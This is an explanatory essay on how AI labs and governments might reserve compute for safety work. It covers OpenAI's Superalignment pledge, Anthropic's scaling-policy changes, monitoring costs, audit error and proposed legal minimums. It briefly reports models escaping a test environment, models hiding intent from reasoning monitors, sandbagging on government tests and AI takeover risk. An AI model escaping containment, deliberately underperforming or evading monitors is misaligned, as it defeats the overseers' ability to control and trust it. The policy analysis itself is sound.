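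A known weakness of ranking plans by regret is that the ranking can depend on plans nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds to the list an enormous reserve that loses 40 if testing is easy and nothing if it is hard. The lowest loss in the hard case is now 0 rather than 5, so the expandable plan's worst regret rises to 15 and it ties with the large reserve.

In robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts run each plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it, rather than giving it a single score. In the three-plan example, they could work out how likely hard testing would have to be for each plan to have the lowest average loss. The small reserve is best if the chance is below about 8 percent, the large one if it is above about 55 percent, and the expandable one anywhere in between. Two directors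 who put the chance at 10 and 50 percent can therefore both vote for the expandable plan. If that plan's hard-case loss rises to 25, it would no longer be chosen under minimax regret, but it still has the lowest average loss for any chance between about 11 and 38 percent.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added the timing in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method they applied to Dutch water management. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, which measures could follow it, and which signs to watch so that they switch in time. A testing institute might begin with a small reserve and an agreement to lease more once demand reaches a set level. If expansion takes six months, an institute that waits until its evaluators are fully booked will be short of capacity for half a year. To avoid that, it has to start expanding when demand reaches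 about 75 percent of capacity if demand grows 5 percent a month, or 56 percent if demand grows 10 percent a month.

### When waiting fails

The safety team in the first example learned which approach worked without doing anything. In practice, finding out usually takes resources. If the team must spend 10 units on a pilot of each approach and can't reuse the results, it has 80 units left for the right one. Waiting is then worth 8.94, and it beats an immediate split only if delay reduces that value by less than 21 percent.

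A funder who can learn whether a project will succeed only by spending on it has a reason to spend in stages. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) models research that the funder can review repeatedly using the latest information. Suppose a project costs 50 and has a 40 percent chance of producing something worth 100. A funder who commits the whole sum loses 10 on average. If the first 5 instead pays for a pilot that reveals whether the project will succeed, the funder can spend the other 45 only when it will, and gains 17 on average. A rule that forbade all spending until the evidence was in would lose that gain, because the pilot that produces the evidence could not be funded.

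Long lead times can remove the benefit of deciding later. If chips take 18 months to arrive and a danger becomes clear six months before the tests are due, an institute that waited to order will get its chips a year too late. Maoz (2008), *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found a similar effect in a model of factory investment. Uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick, but when construction is slow, more uncertainty can encourage investment up to a point, because a firm that waits for good news must then wait for its factory and may miss the good years. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* found that long construction times make the firm's plan much less sensitive to uncertainty, and that for plausible values the firm builds a smaller plant slightly earlier.

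An institute can avoid part of this problem by ordering general-purpose compute early and deciding later what to use it for. The safety team in effect did this, since it already had its 100 units and postponed only the split. This approach works less well for specialist staff.

A rival may also act first during the delay. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that when the first mover has an advantage, the threat of being second reduces the value of waiting and can eliminate it. For testing capacity, the rival might be another buyer of chips or an employer of the same specialists. The safety team could lose up to half its compute while it waited and still do as well as if it had split the 100 units at once, because it would spend the remaining 50 entirely on the right approach. But a 30 percent chance of losing everything would make waiting slightly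 worse than the split.

Delay can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that delays climate policy avoids costs it could never recover, but allows warming it can't undo. Similarly, a lab that postpones its tests and publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall the copies.

Inside a single organisation, the later decision-makers may know more but want something different. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this problem for people who save too little. Their saver will learn more about next year's needs but will also be tempted to overspend, and nobody else can check how great the needs are. The best rule always includes a spending limit that binds when the claimed need is greatest. Under some conditions on how needs vary, the best rule is just a minimum level of saving,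 with free choice above it.

The same model applies to a lab that divides 100 units of compute between products and safety. Suppose the value of each rises with the logarithm of its compute, and product work is worth 0.8 times as much as safety work in a quiet year and 1.2 times as much in a busy one, with both kinds of year equally likely. Safety should then get about 56 units in a quiet year and 45 in a busy one, but only the managers can tell which kind of year it is. If they value safety at 90 percent of its true worth, the lab's board can let them choose between 56 and 45, and they will choose correctly. If they value it at 60 percent, they will describe every year as busy, and the board does better to fix the amount at 50. The case for a fixed reserve is therefore stronger when managers undervalue safety more, and weaker when years differ more. If the board could verify how busy the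 year was, it could set the safety amount accordingly and wouldn't have to choose between a fixed reserve and leaving the decision to managers.

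## Do promises of compute for safety hold when other uses grow?

On July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to "this effort". Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the team never got anything close to that 20 percent.

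### The pledge and the quarterly budget

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said the team got its chips from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and received far less than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's repeated requests. So OpenAI never set up a true reserve, and the team had to compete with other teams for chips each quarter.

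Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team of about 25 published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

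A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. How that compares with the pledge depends on which year's compute is meant. If the fleet had tripled since the pledge, 2 percent of it would be 6 percent of the 2023 amount, still well short of the 20 percent pledged.

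OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, but it did answer five senators who asked in July 2024 whether it would honour the 20 percent and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

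The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If the promise covers all safety efforts, that existing work counts too, and OpenAI could keep the promise without giving any more chips to the research it had announced. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI now has. Leike was more careful in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview three weeks after the announcement, and referred to compute "secured so far".

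OpenAI's process for allocating compute seems to have changed little since. In early 2026, its researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers outside the language-model teams, or granted too little compute to test an idea. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that ChatGPT was crowding out research and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute. Even if that is true, safety could still get very little, because "foundational research" includes work that makes models more capable.

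### How much 20 percent was worth

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings differ a lot once the total grows. Let C be the work that the chips secured by July 2023 could do in a year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that OpenAI's yearly compute starts at C and triples each year. Its total over the four years is then

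C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C

If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole period, safety research would get 0.2C a year, or 0.8C over four years, which is 2 percent of the total. If it meant 0.2C once, spread over the four years, safety research would get 0.5 percent. Twenty percent of the total would have been 8C, ten times the larger figure and forty times the smaller one.

| Reading of the pledge | Share if compute stays flat | Share if it doubles each year | Share if it triples each year |
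|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 0.2C in all | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Tripling is a reasonable guess for OpenAI, given its recent growth. Its president expected the company's compute spending to triple from 2025 to 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

When its compute is growing, a lab also has a reason to deliver late. Under the smallest reading, 0.2C would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute in the first year but only 0.7 percent in the fourth. A lab that waited could keep its promise with a very small share of its compute, though the results would come too late to help with models released in the meantime. The four years end in mid-2027, so on this reading nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken the pledge.

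A fixed quantity still has some merit. In the fourth year of the example, a true 20 percent share would be 5.4C, more than five times all the compute OpenAI had when it made the promise. A team of 25 might not have had enough good experiments to use it on.

### Why a lab might break a promise it meant

A lab can make a sincere promise and later be better off breaking it, even if it has learned nothing new and its goals haven't changed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But people can see that once they have built houses, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build.

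A lab can have reason to break a promise of compute once people have acted on it. Suppose a lab promises chips to a new safety team. If people believe it, good researchers join and the public trusts the lab more, which is worth 8 to the lab. Delivering the chips costs 5 in lost product revenue and produces safety results that the lab values at 3. Making and keeping the promise is therefore worth 8 + 3 − 5 = 6. But once the researchers have joined, the lab already has the 8, and delivering the chips would leave it 2 worse off than keeping them for its products. If researchers foresee this, they don't join, and the lab gets nothing.

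This is the main argument for binding rules. In this example, a lab gets 6 if it can't go back on its promise and 0 if it is free to choose later. So a lab might want a rule that restricts its own later choices, even if its managers value safety as much as its board does.

OpenAI's case partly fits this account, since the announcement was also a job advertisement and the refusals came after researchers had joined. But the fight over Altman's dismissal may explain much of the shortage, and OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about which research was worth doing. After Leike resigned in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that, according to Kahn, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. Such a change could be an honest correction, but a lab that wanted its chips back could also use it as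 an excuse.

A binding rule doesn't distinguish between the two. If product demand raises the cost of delivering the chips from 5 to 12, the promise is worth −1 to the lab over its whole life, and a binding rule would hold the lab to a promise it would have been better off not making. The rule might still be good for everyone else, because people outside the lab also benefit from safety research and the lab's calculation doesn't count those benefits. This is part of the case for setting a minimum share for safety by law.

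### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it had outgrown an earlier promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early text, which would have required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise didn't set aside any compute, but a pause would have taken chips away from training more capable models until the safeguards were adequate.

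Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might find the later safeguards impossible. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it mentioned "heightened competition".

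The trouble with the tests is a good reason to revise the policy, because Anthropic learned of it by trying to apply the thresholds, and a threshold is not much use if nobody can tell whether it has been reached. Competition is a weaker reason, because a pause commitment is largely meant to resist competitive pressure. A pause by one careful lab may well achieve little if less careful rivals carry on, as Anthropic's defenders could argue. But rivals were also racing in 2023, and Anthropic already recognised then that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them.

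In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Stating this exception in advance lets outsiders know about it before they rely on the promise, but the exception also means that the least careful competitor can weaken everyone's safeguards.

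The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The dispute continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the policy change in a list of criticisms of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed steps the company had taken, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively, and accepts that these steps cost the company a good deal.

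Part of the original policy did hold. In 2023, Anthropic described in detail one set of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and it put them into effect in May 2025. It left the safeguards for later models largely undefined because it didn't yet know what those models would be like, and it rewrote that part of the policy before reaching them. The 2023 safeguards were both clearly defined and, by Anthropic's account, affordable, so this case can't show whether clarity or low cost was the reason they held.

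Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. Ten days before the first phase of an ambitious security research project was due on May 15, 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It said the same resources would do more for safety if they went to general security improvements first. If that judgement was correct, a rigid plan would have kept the resources on the less useful project. But a lab that had lost interest in the project could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic also keeps changing the policy itself, and lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

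### Safety costs that grow with use

A lab can also tie safety compute to the activity that creates the danger, so that it grows with that activity without a new decision. OpenAI did this in August 2026, after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Its new monitors read a model's step-by-step reasoning before it acts and check its internal state for signs of trouble. If staff can't clear a warning within 30 minutes, the run stops. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers.

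This 20 percent applies to all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and to all use of a newer model, Astra. It is unrelated to the 20 percent figure from 2023. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute the monitored work takes. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total.

Compute for monitoring would keep up with growth. In the earlier illustration, compute starts at C and triples each year. If the monitored work is always a tenth of the total, monitoring would use 0.02C in the first year, 0.06C in the second, 0.18C in the third and 0.54C in the fourth. The sum is 0.8C, the same as the more generous reading of the Superalignment pledge. Monitoring would start at a tenth of the pledge's yearly amount and end at almost three times that amount.

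Compute for monitoring is probably also easier to protect from other uses than compute for research. A research team has to ask for chips at each budget meeting, and a manager can refuse without stopping anything else. If OpenAI requires a monitor on every covered run, whoever wants the run has to find compute for the monitor too. Managers can still weaken this requirement by covering fewer runs or using monitors that need less compute, and they gain more by doing so as monitoring takes up more compute. The system is also only a few months old.

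But monitoring can't replace a research reserve, because it applies existing methods to today's models. OpenAI acknowledges that reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. A lab has to fund research on better methods before there is any run to charge it to, and the Superalignment team was supposed to do this kind of work.

### Why promises are hard to check

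In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation as examples of safety work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called both figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work.

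The estimate is more than OpenAI has published about its own pledge, but it is easy to misread. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described it as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. If research uses about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as its spending in the first half of 2026 suggests, safety research gets about 4 percent of the total.

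One week is also a small sample. Suppose a lab uses 100 units on research in a normal week, 6 of them for safety. If a big training run adds 50 units the following week, the safety share falls to 4 percent, although the safety team still has its 6 units. A lab that chose which week to report could pick one when the safety share was unusually high. Anthropic says it will publish these measurements regularly, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor them. Both would make selective reporting harder.

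Without figures from the labs, outsiders have to use poor substitutes, such as publication counts. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* finds that the safety share of Anthropic's publications has fallen steadily, but notes that the company may simply have begun to publish more about its products.

Compute should be easier to check than most of what a lab does. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But counting chip-hours doesn't show what the chips were used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary between capability research and other work too fuzzy to classify perfectly, and expect companies to relabel projects if a limit depends on it. They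 would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. It is also unclear, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, whether a lab's total compute includes the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a proper account of a lab's compute use would need. The lab would log every job's chip-hours and owner, and the code and data it used. It would then convert different chips into a common unit and classify each job. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would then check the result.

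In their example of such a disclosure, research that does little for capability uses 4 percent of all compute, capability research uses 64 percent, and programs that check for misuse use another 4 percent. If the lab counts all the non-capability research as safety work, it could truthfully say that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of its compute with the misuse checks included. Unless a promise specifies which measure applies, the lab can pick one afterwards.

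Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. They designed the method to verify a large shift, such as a cut in capability research from about two thirds of all compute to a fifth, and it might work well for that. But if the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example, so a safety reserve that size could disappear completely without an auditor noticing.

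## Should law fix the share of compute that goes to safety?

A law requiring labs to devote a set share of their compute to safety would stop them from quietly diverting it to products when chips were short. But lawmakers would have to set the share before they knew how dangerous later models would be, and inspectors would have to tell safety research from other work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan that tries to address both problems. The group calls its proposals tentative.

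### Seventy, twenty-five and five percent

Under the plan, each frontier lab would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers. It would have to use at least another 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The lab could still earn money from its existing models, but it would develop new ones much more slowly.

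A lab could try to evade the first minimum by having a corporate customer use its model to generate training data and sell the data back, so that capability work looked like customer use. To prevent this, AI Futures would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and would give auditors wide access to check.

The government would phase in the safety minimum, starting at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if a lab in effect used all of it for capability research. Once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to about 25 percent. If the 70 percent rule were already in force, that increase would cut the compute left for capability research from 25 percent to 5 percent.

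The government would also learn to measure how capable the labs' models are, including unreleased ones, and would adjust the minimums accordingly. If capability rose too quickly, the government could raise the customer minimum, and a minimum of 100 percent would effectively pause frontier training. A lab might train its models to do badly on the government's tests. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by using AI to search the lab's research records.

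These figures are far from how Anthropic divided its compute in mid-2026, as the table below shows. An older proposal would have changed less. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Budgets also pay for staff, but the same fraction can be applied to Anthropic's research compute for comparison:

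| | Customers and free users | Safety research | Other research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mid-2026 (rough) | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| A third of research compute to safety | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% |

The two proposals give safety research similar amounts of compute, but the one-third rule leaves almost nine times as much for everything else. If the lab's total compute doubled every six months, other research would be back to its old amount after about three months under the one-third rule and about 22 months under the AI Futures minimums. The AI Futures plan is therefore mainly a way to slow capability research, while the one-third rule funds safety research.

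The 70 percent minimum also depends on customers wanting that much compute. Suppose a lab owns 100 units of compute and can sell only 40 at current prices. If the law counts only chips in use, the lab can run 57 units, with 40 for customers, 14 for safety and 3 for capability, and must leave 43 idle. If the law counts every chip the lab owns, the lab has to cut its prices or rent chips to others until outsiders use 70. Lower prices would help customers, but a newcomer with no customers yet could hardly train its first model, so lawmakers would probably have to exempt small developers.

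### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

AI Futures doubts that a regulator, who knows far less about a lab's projects than the lab does, could separate safety research from capability research. The plan therefore requires labs to publish the results of everything they run on the safety compute and, by default, the code.

Requiring a lab to publish its work reduces what it gains from cheating. A secret experiment that makes models more capable might cost a lab 10 and win it 15 from its rivals. If the lab has to publish the experiment, its rivals can use the improvement too, so the lab still pays 10 but gains little or no lead. An inspector then only has to check whether the lab published the work, not judge its purpose.

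However, publication may make the research less useful. Labs will not want to reveal their best production code and algorithms to rivals, so they may run the experiments on older or simpler systems. The results could then be less informative about the models that most need study. AI Futures would let labs withhold some kinds of code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was still disclosed. But each exception requires the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

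Publishing research also doesn't make it useful. A lab that resented the rule could fill its 25 percent with large, easy experiments that taught people little. Donating the compute to nonprofits would help, because the people choosing the experiments would want them to succeed. Auditors would still have to check how many chip-hours each published project used. Dean and Larsen expect such audits to have a 6 percent error. An error that large could hide a shortfall of the entire reserve at the 5 percent starting level, but less than a quarter of the reserve at 25 percent.

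When AI Futures modelled its plan, it assumed that the 25 percent spent on safety would also advance capability as much as spending an extra 5 percent directly on it. On that assumption, half of the remaining push towards more capable models would come from the safety reserve. AI Futures considers another version of the rule about as promising. Labs would keep the research private, but auditors would confirm its purpose and estimate how much it would improve the lab's models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

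### Why a constant share buys time too early

AI Futures itself raises a serious objection to the plan, that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Suppose AI speeds up its own development, so that four successive steps in capability take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months at full speed. A rule that halves the speed of research doubles each of these times, adding 22.5 months in total. More than half of the extra months come during the first step, and only 1.5 come during the last.

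AI Futures would prefer the opposite pattern. It expects the later steps to be more dangerous. It also expects each month at that stage to be more valuable, because stronger models can help with alignment research and with governing AI. Time at low capability has some value too. For example, if labs can't stop rivals from stealing or copying their models, it may be better to spend longer with models that are less worth stealing.

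The government could correct some of this by tightening the shares as capability rises, but it would have to act fastest when models were improving fastest. In the example, the last step takes 1.5 months at full speed, so it could start and finish between reviews if a regulator reviewed the shares every three months.

AI Futures offers another rule that needs less adjustment. Labs could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Researchers would then work with a model three-quarters of a step behind the newest if models improve by one step a year, and nine steps behind if they improve by one step a month. The rule therefore slows research more when progress is faster, even though the delay stays at nine months. It would also do little harm if the fears of rapid self-improvement turned out to be wrong. But auditors would have to decide which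 uses of a model count as AI research.

### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures thinks the best approach, if governments could run it well, would set no share of compute for safety. Several outside assessors, each with the access of an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require every company to stay below a limit.

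A limit on risk adapts much better than a fixed share of compute. A lab that catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor should withdraw that model, and a risk limit gives it a reason to, unlike a rule about compute. A risk limit also rewards a lab for choosing a safer design that uses ten times as much compute, and lets it move quickly when it can show that doing so is safe.

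AI Futures illustrates the limit with figures it calls highly uncertain. It supposes that the most dangerous stretch of development would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. Careful regulation might lower that chance to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Dividing the remaining risk among three companies allows each an average of roughly 1 percent a month.

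A monthly risk limit keeps total risk low only if the period stays short. If three companies each run an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 42 percent. If the slowdown stretches the period to 30 months, that chance rises to about 60 percent under the same monthly limit. The government would need to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer, or limit total risk instead.

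One assessor's estimate can also determine whether a company must stop. If three assessors put the company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.4 and 2.1 percent, the average is 0.9 and the company may continue. If the third says 3 percent instead, the average is 1.2 and it must stop. Nobody can show from past catastrophes which figure is right, so the company has a strong reason to try to influence the third assessor.

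AI Futures expects such pressure and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand it. It also worries that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A compute share applies equally to every frontier company, and a company that secretly breaks it leaves evidence in the logs. A risk limit also gives companies little reason to support safety research that will be useful only years later, while a reserve for safety research supports that work directly.

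Westover and Sheffield, who work at AI Futures, have since criticized a related idea, that regulators could approve models case by case. In a November essay described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they argued that regulators can't do this because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later, so companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument counts against risk ceilings too, at least until assessors have better methods.

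### Waiting for a date or for a standard

A law could also control when a lab may use a new model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed making labs wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and the lab could use the model for safety work in the meantime. The proposal resembles the nine-month rule from AI Futures but with a much shorter wait, and the wait in Anthropic's own trial version is 14 days.

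A wait like this reserves the newest model for safety research for two or three months. It doesn't reserve any chips, because the lab can keep using older models for capability research. Someone must then decide what counts as safety work, which is the difficulty AI Futures hoped publication would avoid.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a slowdown should give a lab enough time to meet a safety standard rather than last for a fixed period, The Next Web reports. She was responding to OpenAI's decision in August, which she welcomed, to stop one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses.

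Suppose that making a new model safe takes 30 days for half of all models and 150 days for the other half. A fixed wait of 75 days is 45 days too long for the easy models and 75 days too short for the hard ones. A rule that makes the lab wait until a model meets a safety standard would give each model the time it needs, if someone can tell when the standard has been met. If the lab decides, it has a reason to declare every model safe after 30 days.

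Amodei's proposal combines the two kinds of wait. With a 60-day minimum and an agency that extends the wait when necessary, models that are easy to test wait 30 days longer than they need to, and hard ones get the 150 days they need. The easy models wait the extra 30 days so that no lab can negotiate the minimum down. If the agency is weak, the hard models will also go ahead after 60 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waits too short and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

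Standards have a poor record so far. Anthropic's original pause commitment was a wait of this kind, and the company dropped it partly because its tests couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in the regulation plan OpenAI published in June, which depends on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

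Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on compute but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts they would constrain a lab that wanted to evade them. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he doesn't know how to specify a report that companies such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

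### Moving compute only after a warning

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would not reallocate compute yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan take seriously the risk that AI will soon automate AI research, but find it unclear how much this would speed up progress. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even then, shortages of compute or diminishing returns to research could keep capability growing at about today's rate.

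*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes two steps for slowing down if that becomes necessary. The government would first specify the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If labs crossed that level, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues want any policy adopted now to have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. A permanent 25 percent share would be hard to justify by that standard, since it would divert just as much compute whether or not labs automate their research.

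The futurist Ramez Naam gives a reason to doubt that they will ever need the second step. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. But METR has since found that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some researchers attribute the speedup to Anthropic's spending on compute, which grew even faster. If they are right, the speedup is only weak evidence about whether AI can sustain its own progress.

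AI Futures and the Institute for Progress are closer than their headline proposals suggest. AI Futures is confident about imposing severe limits only from about the time AI can do all of a lab's software engineering, which its team's median estimates in August put between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it recommends a trial safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, so that labs and auditors can work out the publication rules. The Institute for Progress also wants preparation, but it would limit legally required public disclosure mainly to how labs manage risks and let labs choose whether to publish scientific results.

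They differ more over the danger of waiting. AI Futures warns that a government that plans to act at a threshold may change its mind, or may not agree that labs have crossed it until they have passed more dangerous ones. A trial at 5 percent seems a reasonable answer, because it would take little compute from other uses and show whether auditors can enforce a share at all. The government would learn less from it about enforcing a 25 percent share, which labs would have much more reason to evade.

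### Leaving the decision to the labs

US policy does not currently require any share of compute to go to safety. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

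The accord leaves each company free to decide how much compute any of this needs. It is voluntary and one page long, though it says its steps might later become law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. An outside auditor who reports to a board committee could also check a compute share, so the accord might make it easier to introduce a minimum share later. Amodei signed it but says self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

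David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", opposes going further. In September he argued that labs which want to slow down can do so without Washington's permission, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. This is a fair challenge to companies that ask for regulation, since no law stops Anthropic from giving 25 percent of its compute to safety research. The usual reply is that a lab which does this alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a legal minimum slows them all.

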